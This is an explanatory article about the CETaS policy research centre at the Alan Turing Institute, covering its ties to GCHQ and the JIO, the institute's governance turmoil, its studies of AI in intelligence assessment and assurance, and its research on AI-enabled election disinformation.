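# The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute

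## What CETaS is and how it is tied to government

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a policy research centre within the London-based Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in June 2022. Its researchers study how AI and other new technologies affect British national security. They write mostly for officials facing decisions such as whether an analyst may rely on a machine's output, how worried to be about fake videos before an election, and what to do if a foreign supplier cuts off access to its models. CETaS cannot require anyone to follow its advice, and some of the bodies it hopes to persuade also commission its work.

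Two of those bodies belong to the intelligence system. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, intercepts and analyses communications and helps to defend British networks. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) produces all-source assessments, which combine secret reporting with open information into a single judgement for ministers and senior officials. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a newer body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

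Much of CETaS's advice to all of them concerns assurance, the testing and documentation that give someone grounds for trusting an AI system in a given use. The use matters because a system that translates speech well enough to sort recordings may not translate it well enough to support a decision on military action.

### The Turing, its defence work and its money

The Alan Turing Institute originated in a 2013 letter, "The Age of Algorithms", from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. According to a government *Case study*, one of the letter's twelve recommendations was to create a national centre for research on algorithms and data science, which the council suggested naming after Alan Turing.

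The institute started work in 2015 as a charity and is run by a board of trustees, not by ministers. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25*, its legal members are the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research. Each founding member may have one trustee on the board. There must be at least as many independent trustees as members' trustees, and the independent chair has the casting vote.

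The government provides much of the Turing's funding. In the year to March 2025 the institute had an income of £49.0 million, of which £20.3 million came from EPSRC, whose core grant is worth £100 million over the five years to March 2029. Another £14.4 million, or 29% of the total, came through a subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, which receives the income from the institute's defence and security partnership. The subsidiary may have other customers, so the share from defence and security may be lower than 29%. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence are both strategic partners of the Turing. The institute's financial review does not separate out CETaS's share of this income, and the closest available staff figure is for the whole institute, which had about 440 employees in 2024.

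CETaS grew out of the Turing's defence and security programme, most of which is technical. The Turing also set up a defence AI research centre with the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* lists AI war gaming and the management of multiple sensors among the research centre's subjects. CETaS's stated mission, by contrast, is to give British security policymakers evidence-based, interdisciplinary research on new technologies, according to the launch notice, techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). Paul Killworth, then the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, publicly endorsed CETaS. It opened with an analysis of disinformation in Russia's war in Ukraine and a paper on open-source intelligence written with the Royal United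 Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank.

CETaS also drew staff from RUSI. Alexander Babuta, its director in its early years, and Ardi Janjeva, who was still writing for it in January 2026, co-wrote a RUSI paper on AI and national security in 2020. In the Turing's hierarchy above CETaS, Professor Tim Watson directed defence and national security research in 2024-25, and George Williamson has led the institute since 2026.

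### How a study is made

CETaS carries out commissioned studies and also starts its own, alone or with a partner. The fullest example of its procedure is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI in intelligence assessment that the JIO and GCHQ commissioned. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the academic and unofficial literature, then interviewed and held focus groups with people in the intelligence agencies and assessment bodies. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-derived intelligence in an invented scenario.

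Several readers commented on a draft, including Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ. The acknowledgements list others by first name only, which probably means they were serving intelligence staff.

The recommendations come last, and most of them name the body that should act, which is useful because anyone can later ask that body whether it did. The 2024 report recommends that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for government analysts, write guidance, that the UK Intelligence Assessment Academy work out what training analysts need, and that the JIO and the National Security Secretariat coordinate expert briefings before important decisions. It also recommends training for decision-makers themselves, but names nobody to provide it.

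Research reports of this kind contain most of the centre's original evidence. An earlier one, on the security risks of generative AI, drew on open literature and interviews with more than 50 experts, according to Safe and Trusted AI's *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024). Briefing papers are shorter and address a narrower or more urgent question. Expert analyses are shorter still and closer to informed articles than to studies, so they deserve less weight as evidence. But a publication's method matters more than its format. Interviews are good evidence of what officials believe and say they need, but much weaker evidence of how often a threat occurs or how well an AI system performs.

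Commissions are the most direct channel between the centre and government, but there are others. The Turing's Defence and Security Programme supported the 2024 study. The centre's staff also meet government and industry partners every quarter to discuss recent and coming technologies, and *CETaS Outlook* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026) lists themes from a year of those meetings. The meetings probably influence what the centre considers worth studying, and they happen before anyone has written a research question. Outsiders can join the free CETaS Network, which brings students, researchers and practitioners to its workshops and events (University of Aberdeen, *Interested in the security implications of emerging technologies?*). Research bodies can also submit written evidence to parliamentary select committees, a route that no government department controls.

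Some CETaS projects take up a priority that ministers have already announced. CETaS studied the British market for AI assurance in defence and security with CSEP, a centre at Imperial College London that works on UK competitiveness. The government had made the growth of independent assurance firms a priority in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The researchers found that defence and security organisations widely accept the need for assurance but differ greatly in how well they do it. They left open how much assurance work those organisations should do in-house rather than buy.

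### Whether it can judge the agencies that commission it

GCHQ commissions work from CETaS and is a partner of its parent institute, so CETaS has obvious reasons not to embarrass GCHQ. A commissioner can influence a report without censoring it, by choosing the question. For example, the JIO and GCHQ asked how analysts should communicate AI-enriched intelligence (CETaS's term for intelligence that comes wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI), which presupposes that the agencies will use the technology.

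The report makes six recommendations, none of which is for an agency to stop or postpone any use of AI. Its first key finding is that analysts who decline to use AI risk breaching their profession's standard of comprehensive coverage. In the foreword, the director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body for which the JIO prepares assessments, make much the same case for adopting AI and call the report groundbreaking.

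Defenders of the arrangement can point out that an outsider could not have done the work. Few university researchers could put senior security officials through a simulated crisis or spend seven months interviewing inside the agencies. Hughes and colleagues also state that the views in the report are their own and do not necessarily represent those of the Turing or any other organisation.

That statement is weak evidence of independence, because it is standard wording that a centre would print even if it had lost its independence. The access is real, but it shows only that CETaS could learn about the agencies, not that it can publish freely. The content of the report is better evidence. The report concludes that AI worsens the uncertainty already present in intelligence assessment. It also recommends a formal accreditation programme for the AI systems that analysts use, which would cost money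 and could keep a favoured tool out of service. A sponsor who wanted only praise would have had little reason to welcome the finding or the recommendation.

On this evidence, CETaS seems able to criticise how the agencies use AI, but whether it could tell them not to use AI for a particular purpose is unproven. A commissioned study whose sponsor openly disputed the findings, or published terms setting out who may cut text before release, would help to settle the question.

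The conflict of interest is also weaker when CETaS studies election interference or online crime, because it is then writing mostly about criminals, hostile states and technology companies, and GCHQ has less to lose from unwelcome findings. Legal oversight of the agencies is mainly the job of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, so if CETaS were too close to the agencies, the harm would be bad advice that looked independent.

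### The Turing's upheaval

Since 2024, the larger threat to the centre's position has been trouble at its parent institute. In April 2024 an independent panel concluded that the Turing's governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). Managers then reviewed more than 100 research projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. They opened a redundancy consultation that affected about 140 staff, and 93 employees wrote to the board in December 2024 to say they had no confidence in the executive.

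In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the institute's board. The minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that September that Kyle had proposed moving the institute's focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability (his answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute*). Kyle also wanted new leadership and warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding. Jean Innes, the chief executive, resigned on 27 August. Staff had meanwhile complained to the Charity Commission about governance and internal culture. The commission gave the trustees formal advice in March 2026 and closed the case without a statutory inquiry.

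In October 2025 the Turing responded with a new programme. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) describes the programme's defence mission as building AI tools to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack. The Turing also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore who had commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise on how it could best support the government's ambitions in defence, security and intelligence. Crawford's recommendations were due to go to the board that November, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*.

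UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the institute's funder and the umbrella body to which EPSRC belongs, then published a review of the institute, which UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) reported on 2 April 2026. The reviewers found scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money not yet satisfactory. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, they wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, clearer priorities, and a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026, to be independently assessed.

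Two of the panel's other recommendations could affect the institute's independence in opposite ways. The panel recommended reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny, which would give the institute's researchers reviewers who are not their customers. It also recommended giving key stakeholders representation on the board, which would put customers among the trustees if those stakeholders include the defence and security departments.

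The Turing's new chief executive, George Williamson, comes from the customer side, having run HM Government Communications Centre, which builds equipment for the intelligence agencies. The Turing announced his appointment in February 2026, before UKRI published its review. In an October interview, summarised in Stan's *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026), Williamson said that national resilience would be the institute's main focus, from guarding critical systems to spotting state-backed disinformation. By 30 November, discussion of the Turing had become more positive, and Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". That finding concerns the whole institute's use of public money, not the quality of CETaS's research.

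Kyle's old department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has lost its functions. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes how the prime minister redistributed them in July 2026. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce now works close to the prime minister. Online safety and disinformation went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. CETaS papers on election deepfakes and on frontier AI are therefore now most relevant to different departments.

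The centre also competes with experts inside government. Jade Leung, who helped establish AISI, became its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser in autumn 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

CETaS has remained part of the Turing's defence work through these changes. The institute's 2024-25 annual report groups it with two technical centres, one for defence AI and one for AI in cyber defence. Anna Knack's staff profile in the Turing's research repository lists CETaS under "Defence and national security, Core Research". Its subjects suit the new mission well. Williamson worries about AI that a foreign government or company could switch off, and CETaS's 2026 roadmap on AI sovereignty addresses the same problem.

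It is harder to say whether the Turing, which is under pressure to deliver capabilities, will keep funding policy research. Williamson wants it to build smaller, nationally owned models. In October 2026 the institute advertised a permanent post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at up to £115,000 a year. UKRI's published recommendations don't name any individual centre, so they don't protect CETaS or single it out for cuts.

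## Using AI in intelligence assessment

Before intelligence reaches a minister, officials set a requirement, agencies such as GCHQ collect material that might meet it, and analysts in the JIO and similar bodies write an assessment. AI can be used during collection, for instance to translate an intercepted call, or during analysis, to search or summarise reports. In both cases, Hughes and colleagues hold the analysts who write the assessment responsible for judging the AI's limits.

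CETaS's earlier work on the subject focused mainly on analysts. In 2022 Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta studied human-machine teaming, meaning how people and software divide a task. They concluded that AI would probably help most with processing, sorting and prioritising large volumes of data. In 2023 Carter and GCHQ's chief data scientist, writing as "Adam C", published an article on where large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could be useful in intelligence work. The 2024 study for the JIO and GCHQ examined what senior officials reading an assessment need to know about how AI contributed to it.

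### The case for using AI, and the risks

British analysts work to the Common Analytical Standards, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains. The government created that post after Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on Iraqi weapons, which found that key judgements before the war had not reflected how weak the evidence for them was. The standards require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

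The argument that analysts may have a duty to use AI depends on the word "comprehensive". The volume of available data has grown enormously, and analysts short of time narrow their search to the sources that look most relevant. If AI would find evidence that no other method would, an analyst who declines to use it leaves that evidence unexamined. One interviewee warned that this could end in "intelligence failure". Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI support could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year.

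The argument that refusing AI breaches the standard seems right, but in the body of the report it applies only where someone has demonstrated that the AI adds insight. The executive summary omits that condition and reads as a more general case for adoption. AI can also make coverage worse, because a system tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material and leave the rest unexamined.

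Other risks affect the remaining standards. Nobody can properly audit a conclusion if the system that produced it is opaque. A model trained on past military assessments may repeat them instead of reflecting present circumstances. Errors can also compound when one model feeds another. For example, a translation system may pick the wrong word, a second system may classify that word as a threat, and a third may summarise the threat without mentioning the uncertainty. If the output then guides collection, the agency gathers more data resembling what the model already flagged, and the model's confidence rises without good reason. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which model performance declined over time in 91% of cases, as live data drifted from the training data.

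People can also introduce errors. A minister who sees an early AI-enriched warning of an imminent attack may still believe the danger is high after human analysts lower the estimate. Checking the AI's output by hand would help, but could cancel out the time saved by using it. The report's most practical safeguard is for analysts to ask, before using an opaque model, whether a method they can explain would answer the question just as well.

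### What officials did with a machine's verdict

The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and on a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies. The exercise, held on 24 January 2024, used an election security scenario in which the officials had to respond to fictitious outputs from an invented but technically plausible classifier, a system that sorts items into categories.

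According to Hughes and colleagues, the officials questioned the AI-enriched intelligence much harder than they normally questioned other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from open or secret sources that a person could follow. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used the classifier's output to start an investigation or direct further collection, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

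That distinction between events and causes is sensible because testers can check whether a classifier has correctly identified a fake account, but they rarely have known answers about why a government created it. The demand for corroboration is harder to satisfy. Part of the case for AI is that it can find patterns too complex for people to see, and human-readable sources are least likely to confirm those findings.

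The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how the model had been trained and tested and how it had performed in use. Those with more expertise led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant, who said they knew "so little about AI", did not feel confident enough to make a decision.

The exercise involved only sixteen people in one scenario, and because they talked to each other, their reactions were not fully independent. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed. Officials who know that someone is studying their trust in AI have a reason to look careful, so the exercise may overstate their caution. The researchers also describe no parallel round in which officials received the same information from a human source, which means the finding of extra scrutiny rests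 on a comparison with normal practice rather than a controlled test.

The study left out tampering with AI systems by adversaries, AI-enriched intelligence from allies, and the use of AI to justify warrants. Tampering seems the most serious omission, because a hostile state that knows how a classifier works can try to fool it. The report is unclassified, so it does not discuss how much AI the assessment bodies were already using.

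### From error rates to a single word

Ministers don't have time to study a model's test results, so someone has to condense them. Hughes and colleagues propose doing this in stages, a process they call dimensionality reduction. An invented example shows how it works.

Suppose an agency uses a classifier before an election to look for social media accounts run by a foreign state. Its developers test it on 10,000 accounts, knowing that the state runs 500 of them. Analysts then use it on another 10,000 accounts, of which the state runs only 50, though the analysts do not know this. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates on both sets, the results are as follows.

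| Invented example | Test | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts run by the state | 500 | 50 |
| State accounts correctly flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Genuine users wrongly flagged | 150 | 157 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 22% |
| Share of all accounts sorted correctly | 98% | 98% |

The analyst should start with detail of this kind, along with the origin of the model and its training data. The first step reduces this detail to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. If "accuracy" means the share of all accounts sorted correctly, the analyst writes down 98%. This figure is the same in both columns, although almost four in five flags are wrong in live use. It also combines two errors with very different consequences, accusing a genuine user of working for a foreign state and missing an account that does.

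Suppose the developers have run the test five times. The system found 450 of the 500 state accounts in each of the first four runs, but only 300 in the fifth, after the state changed its methods. Overall accuracy fell only from 98% to 96.5%, so the analyst records the system's consistency as high. The record does not show that the system has just started to miss two in five state accounts, or that the state's change of methods caused the decline.

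The analyst then combines the two measures into one rating of "statistical confidence". Hughes and colleagues let the analyst judge how to weigh them. An excellent but erratic system could therefore get the same rating as a mediocre but steady one, though the two need different precautions.

Finally, the rating helps the analyst choose words from the Probability Yardstick, the standard scale in British assessments for tying phrases such as "unlikely" and "highly likely" to ranges of probability. The rating also informs a separate statement of analytical confidence. In the example, the analyst also has a human source and some open-source research, and writes that the state is "likely" to be running a campaign. The minister cannot tell from that word whether the judgement would still hold if the classifier were wrong.

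Some of this loss is unavoidable. Analysts already condense their doubts about human sources, and one interviewee said that a report which takes skill to interpret "has gone wrong". The problem in the example is the measure chosen at the first step. An analyst who passed on the share of flags that were correct, with an estimate for live use, would give the minister a much better basis for a decision.

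The scheme also suits classifiers better than language models, though the report's definition of AI-enriched intelligence covers both. A classifier makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so testers can count its mistakes. But a language model may leave out an important caveat when it summarises a set of reports, and no standard error rate measures such omissions.

### The recommendations and the government's response

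Hughes and colleagues want official guidance to standardise the terms that analysts use for AI-related doubts and to specify when an assessment should mention AI. Participants generally thought that in most final assessments, analysts need only state that they used AI. Even that might distract readers where AI played a minor part, such as helping to check a source, and describing a tool in detail could lead them to give it too much weight.

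They also recommend reporting in layers. Anyone should be able to understand the assessment, and readers who want more could ask for details of the system's performance and limitations, perhaps in a technical annex. But readers have to know what to ask for, and in the exercise the least expert officials tended to stop taking part in the discussion.

Short expert briefings just before a high-stakes meeting would probably help those officials more, although the proposal makes the briefings optional. The researchers cite the pandemic, when Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled with scientific terms and statistics, according to evidence given to the Covid-19 Inquiry. They expect the briefings to become unnecessary as officials grow used to AI.

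Analysts would get training in how to question and challenge models, including practice in simulated settings. Decision-makers would get basic briefings on AI, which the report says should "build their trust" in assessments that draw on it. That aim suits sponsors who want to use the technology, but it is questionable because training should make officials' trust depend on how good a system is.

The most demanding recommendation is for accreditation. In 2024 the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems and no process for accrediting them. A central programme would set minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and the recording of bias. Each agency would then test whether a system suited a particular problem, and the programme would accredit the agency's testing process. Testing by each agency makes sense because a system can meet general standards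 and still be wrong for a given task.

The public response committed ministers to very little. In *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the UK government's announcement of 23 April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The announcement accepted none of the six recommendations by name. It described existing government measures instead, including a general framework for civil servants on using generative AI.

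Most of the later evidence concerns accreditation. CETaS and CSEP researchers interviewed officials and suppliers between August and October 2025 for a study of the assurance market. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reported that no authoritative, independent organisation existed to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security. This suggests that the accreditation programme proposed in 2024 had not visibly started, although the proposal did not require an independent body. The study did find national security organisations using model documentation, standard question sets and ethics panels, which resembles the agency-level testing that CETaS had recommended. One interviewee said these practices had developed rapidly over the previous five years, so some of them probably predate CETaS's recommendation. The guidance,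 training and briefings would happen largely inside government, so outsiders would be unlikely to see them.

### Checking AI that the agencies buy

An accreditor needs a record of what a system is and how well it works, which is harder to get when a company built the system. Three months before the report on decision-making, *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposed a way to compile this record. For the paper, Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

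Many developers already publish model cards, short files that describe a model's purpose, training data and limitations. GCHQ has its own software for storing them, Bailo, which puts each card through a technical review and a policy review. But one government interviewee complained that people could "just write down an opinion" on a card. A card also describes only one model, whereas a product may combine several models with other software and safeguards.

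Powell and Oswald therefore designed a system card, which covers the whole product and asks for evidence beside each entry. It has six parts:

- a summary for senior readers
- the system's purpose and legal basis
- its supply chain
- its performance and security
- ethical considerations
- plans for monitoring and review.

Ideally, the supplier and the agency fill in the card together, and different people then assess it. For the invented classifier, the card would state which non-AI methods the agency had considered, where the training data came from, and why the testers had chosen their measures. The researchers also expect agencies to run their own performance tests in most cases, because a supplier cannot fully reproduce the conditions of use. Such a test could have revealed the fall from 75% to 22%.

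Suppliers may not want to answer, so the framework also relies on contracts. One police lawyer said that "contract is king." Clauses could allow audits and spot checks, require evidence of where data came from, and oblige the supplier to preserve a copy of the system as it stood when harm occurred. Contracts work best for a customer with bargaining power. An agency that adapts a widely sold commercial product may have no relationship with its maker, and must then gather what evidence it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

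Powell and Oswald acknowledge that their framework is unfinished. It needs a list of approved tests, which they left to future work. Interviewees thought that methods for checking an AI system's security were immature. Nobody had settled how much risk was acceptable, or whether a supplier's refusal to reveal its training data should count as a warning sign. Reviewers with the right mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge were scarce, and without them a completed card could create false confidence. The researchers illustrated the framework only with hypothetical cases, and mainly recommended trying it on real ones.

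The government's public portfolio of assurance techniques includes the framework, listed as the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*. This does not show that any agency has used the card. According to the entry, the method needs considerable organisational capacity and depends on information that suppliers may be reluctant to share.

Turing researchers also studied similar questions in defence. In September 2025 Knack and colleagues published a report on assuring uncrewed systems that use AI, which Karner and colleagues cite when discussing in-house model and system cards. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's main policy on dependable AI, lists a template model card and sets of assurance questions among its early internal guidance. The resemblance to CETaS's work is weak evidence of influence, because model cards were already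 common in industry.

### Why the assurance market is thin

An agency without enough skilled reviewers could pay an outside firm to test its AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents such assurance as a way to build confidence in AI and so encourage its use. The AI assurance market across the whole UK economy was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but Karner and colleagues found shortages of both sellers and buyers in defence and security. They drew on 15 interviews and a literature review, which is enough to identify obstacles but not to measure how much each one matters.

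Suppliers struggle to learn what these customers need because the data and intended uses are often secret. Official guidance calls for "safe" or "responsible" AI without specifying what a system must do to qualify. Some assurance firms concentrate on frontier AI when customers also need help with more ordinary systems. Contracts are short, and a small company may not survive the gap between a pilot and a larger order.

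Some officials who buy AI systems see assurance as box-ticking, or assume that any system they buy has already been through it. Those who do want it cannot easily tell a good provider from a bad one, because no certification scheme exists. Many therefore adapt their own processes, which leaves outside firms with fewer customers and less reason to invest. Security clearance requirements further limit the choice of providers. Procurement is also slow, and one official said that buying models the way the ministry buys tanks would yield "one model a decade". *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that recent funding commitments have not yet created a process that can deliver AI safely and quickly enough.

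The intelligence agencies depend least on outside assurance firms. They adopted AI early, when there were few such firms to hire, and built their own expertise. They still do most of the work themselves and use outside tools for specialised tests. For live facial recognition, the police relied on the National Physical Laboratory, which handled independent testing of accuracy and bias and subcontracted a private company. The armed forces use both in-house and outside assurance, and several interviewees called outside help "critical" because the Ministry of Defence lacks the staff to do everything itself.

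In-house testing keeps secrets safe and builds knowledge, but the agency may already want to use the system it is judging. One interviewee favoured a compromise in which government sets the criteria, suppliers test against them, and government then validates the results itself or through another firm. This looks like the most workable arrangement for a large organisation such as the Ministry of Defence. It would still need officials who can write a precise standard and recognise a poor test, and interviewees in both the 2024 and 2026 studies said government was short of people with those skills.

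## Measuring AI misuse in elections and online crime

CETaS relies on indirect evidence when it studies influence operations, which are organised attempts to shape opinion or behaviour, often by deception. Its researchers count incidents, trace how some of them spread, and look for election results that differ from what the polls predicted. They cannot measure the effect on votes directly, because nobody can observe how people would have voted if a fake video had never appeared.

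Sam Stockwell led the centre's three reports on the 2024 elections, which came out in May, September and November. Their figures do not all measure the same thing, so they do not form a trend.

### What the 2024 reports counted

In the May report, published before the UK general election of 4 July, the researchers found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes the 112 as elections since January 2023, but according to King's College London's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, they included votes still "forthcoming in 2024". The 17% share therefore probably understates how common interference was in elections already held. The figure also gives equal weight to an election with one fake recording and an election with hundreds.

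The researchers compared election results with polling data to look for an effect on votes, and found no clear evidence of a significant difference. They divided the threats into three kinds. Campaign threats are attempts to change how people vote. Information threats confuse voters or undermine confidence in the outcome, and infrastructure threats target election systems and officials, for instance with AI-written phishing emails. Comparing results with polls mainly tests for campaign threats.

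In its September report, CETaS identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK campaign, as IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* reported, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The UK cases included xenophobic AI-generated images that a Russian-linked network posted on Facebook, and deepfakes that domestic users made to mock politicians.

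In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, a January 2025 submission to MPs, Stockwell writes that CETaS found its British material by monitoring open sources that discussed AI in the campaign. This method would probably have missed any fake that no journalist, fact-checker or researcher had noticed, so the count of 16 is best read as a minimum. The submission gives no threshold of views or shares for calling a case viral.

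The November report covered the US presidential election, where CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, an account of the report by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025), a short summary of the findings, gives no US figure to compare with the 16 and the 11. The most common cases were smears, such as a video in which Kamala Harris appeared to make derogatory remarks about Donald Trump. Others included invented celebrity endorsements, fake American news outlets with links to Russia and Iran, and bot networks. Some Chinese-linked bots ran polls on campaign issues, which let their operators collect demographic information about voters for later use.

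CETaS also commissioned an analysis of how three of the most prominent American deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts sharing a parody video of Harris all belonged to well-known right-leaning figures and showed no signs of being bots. The video's circulation peaked after Elon Musk, who had publicly backed Trump, reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempted assassination of Trump. Its ten main amplifiers included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation, all of which reported that it was fake.

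This is good evidence that people, sometimes including careful journalists, can make a deepfake famous. It is weaker evidence about AI disinformation in general, because the researchers chose three fakes that were already famous, which excluded content that bots push quietly to small groups.

### Whether AI changed any votes

Stockwell told MPs that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected results in 2024. The available evidence supports that wording. But in the same submission, Stockwell explained why there was no such effect, saying that AI-made content was scarce compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that its viewers often agreed with it already. These are reasons to expect a small effect, but they cannot show that none occurred. The IET went further in its news report, stating that AI fakes "did not meaningfully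 impact election results".

Comparing election results with polls could detect only a large effect. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whereas a shift of half a point can decide a marginal seat. The comparison would also miss a fake that changed minds a month before the vote, because both the polls and the result would move, leaving no gap between them.

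Other researchers reached similar conclusions about 2024. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, judged AI-enabled disinformation campaigns "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) called it "very unlikely" that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine Canada's next election. It put the chance at roughly 10–30%, which is substantial for so serious an outcome.

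CETaS does not claim that AI had no effect on elections, and its evidence could not support that claim. In one survey, 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so the true share could be far lower, but it is unlikely to be zero. CETaS's view is that deepfakes mostly reinforced existing beliefs, but that could still affect an election, since a video that converts no opponents might persuade a supporter to vote.

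In May 2026, Stockwell told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that only about 6% of voters in a survey by Turing colleagues could recall seeing a specific political deepfake during the 2024 campaign (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The committee's chair, Florence Eshalomi, asked how many of that 6% had recognised it as a fake, and Stockwell had no figure. The question matters because a voter who took a fake for real footage may not report having seen a deepfake.

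Better data from the platforms would help, because outsiders can often see how many views a post received but not who saw it, where they live, or whether the platform's algorithm promoted it. In October 2026 the chief executive of the Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, said it had detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election. A count of viral deepfakes would miss this kind of interference. Ball (2026) notes in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that it would probably require the involvement of a social media company.

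With records of exposure, researchers could compare turnout in similar areas where many or few people had seen a fake. This could rule out larger effects, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because people whose feeds fill with political fakes probably already differ from other voters. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* found no agreed framework for measuring how foreign influence campaigns affect the UK, whether or not they use AI.

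The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative made a more basic objection in written evidence to Parliament. CETaS counts AI content that people can identify, such as deepfakes, but the initiative considers AI's direct power to persuade more consequential. The criticism seems fair, because a chatbot can talk someone out of voting without leaving a viral post to count.

### Damage to trust

CETaS is more confident that AI has done indirect harm. Its researchers found users asking in comment sections how to tell whether political material was real, and some remained unsure even after fact-checkers had exposed a fake. During the UK campaign, internet users accused a real candidate of being AI-generated because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. In the US, people spread a false rumour that Joe Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was a deepfake.

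These cases show that AI causes confusion, but not how common the confusion is or whether trust fell overall. Finding out would require asking people the same questions before and after they saw AI fakes. The Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) comes closer. It surveyed about 735 people in February 2026. Almost all had heard of AI-generated fake news, and most expected it to have at least a fair amount of influence on the Scottish Parliament election. But a survey of expectations measures worry, some of which may come from warnings about AI. CETaS acknowledges this risk and advises against too much negative speculation.

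The harm to individuals is better documented. Female politicians depicted in deepfake pornography during the 2024 campaign said they felt distressed and "sick". Stockwell warned that such cases could discourage women from standing for election, which would change the choice of candidates.

### The November 2024 recommendations

CETaS grouped its proposals by the stage at which they would act on false content. Several concern Ofcom, the communications regulator, or provenance records, which show where content came from and how it was edited.

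| Area | Examples of CETaS's proposals |
|---|---|
| Curtailing generation | Review defamation, privacy and electoral law; embed provenance records in government content |
| Constraining dissemination | Set benchmarks for deepfake detectors; write an Ofcom code of conduct on disinformation; expand guidance for parties on using AI |
| Counteracting engagement | Revise press guidance on covering viral disinformation |
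| Empowering society | Give trusted researchers data from platforms; analyse gaps in regulators' powers; teach digital literacy in schools |

The researchers also wanted digitally edited campaign adverts to carry provenance records, and a committee of senior officials, like Canada's, to warn the public about serious disinformation during a campaign.

Work on detection has advanced furthest. According to a government letter of January 2026, summarised in Beyond the Vote (2026), officials and companies were assessing deepfake detection tools and preparing a framework for industry to adopt. The Electoral Commission ran a detection pilot before the May 2026 elections in England, Scotland and Wales. It is now developing a system to alert candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing on social media. The Commission shared its pilot results with Stockwell, so it is in contact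 with CETaS, but this does not show that CETaS prompted the work.

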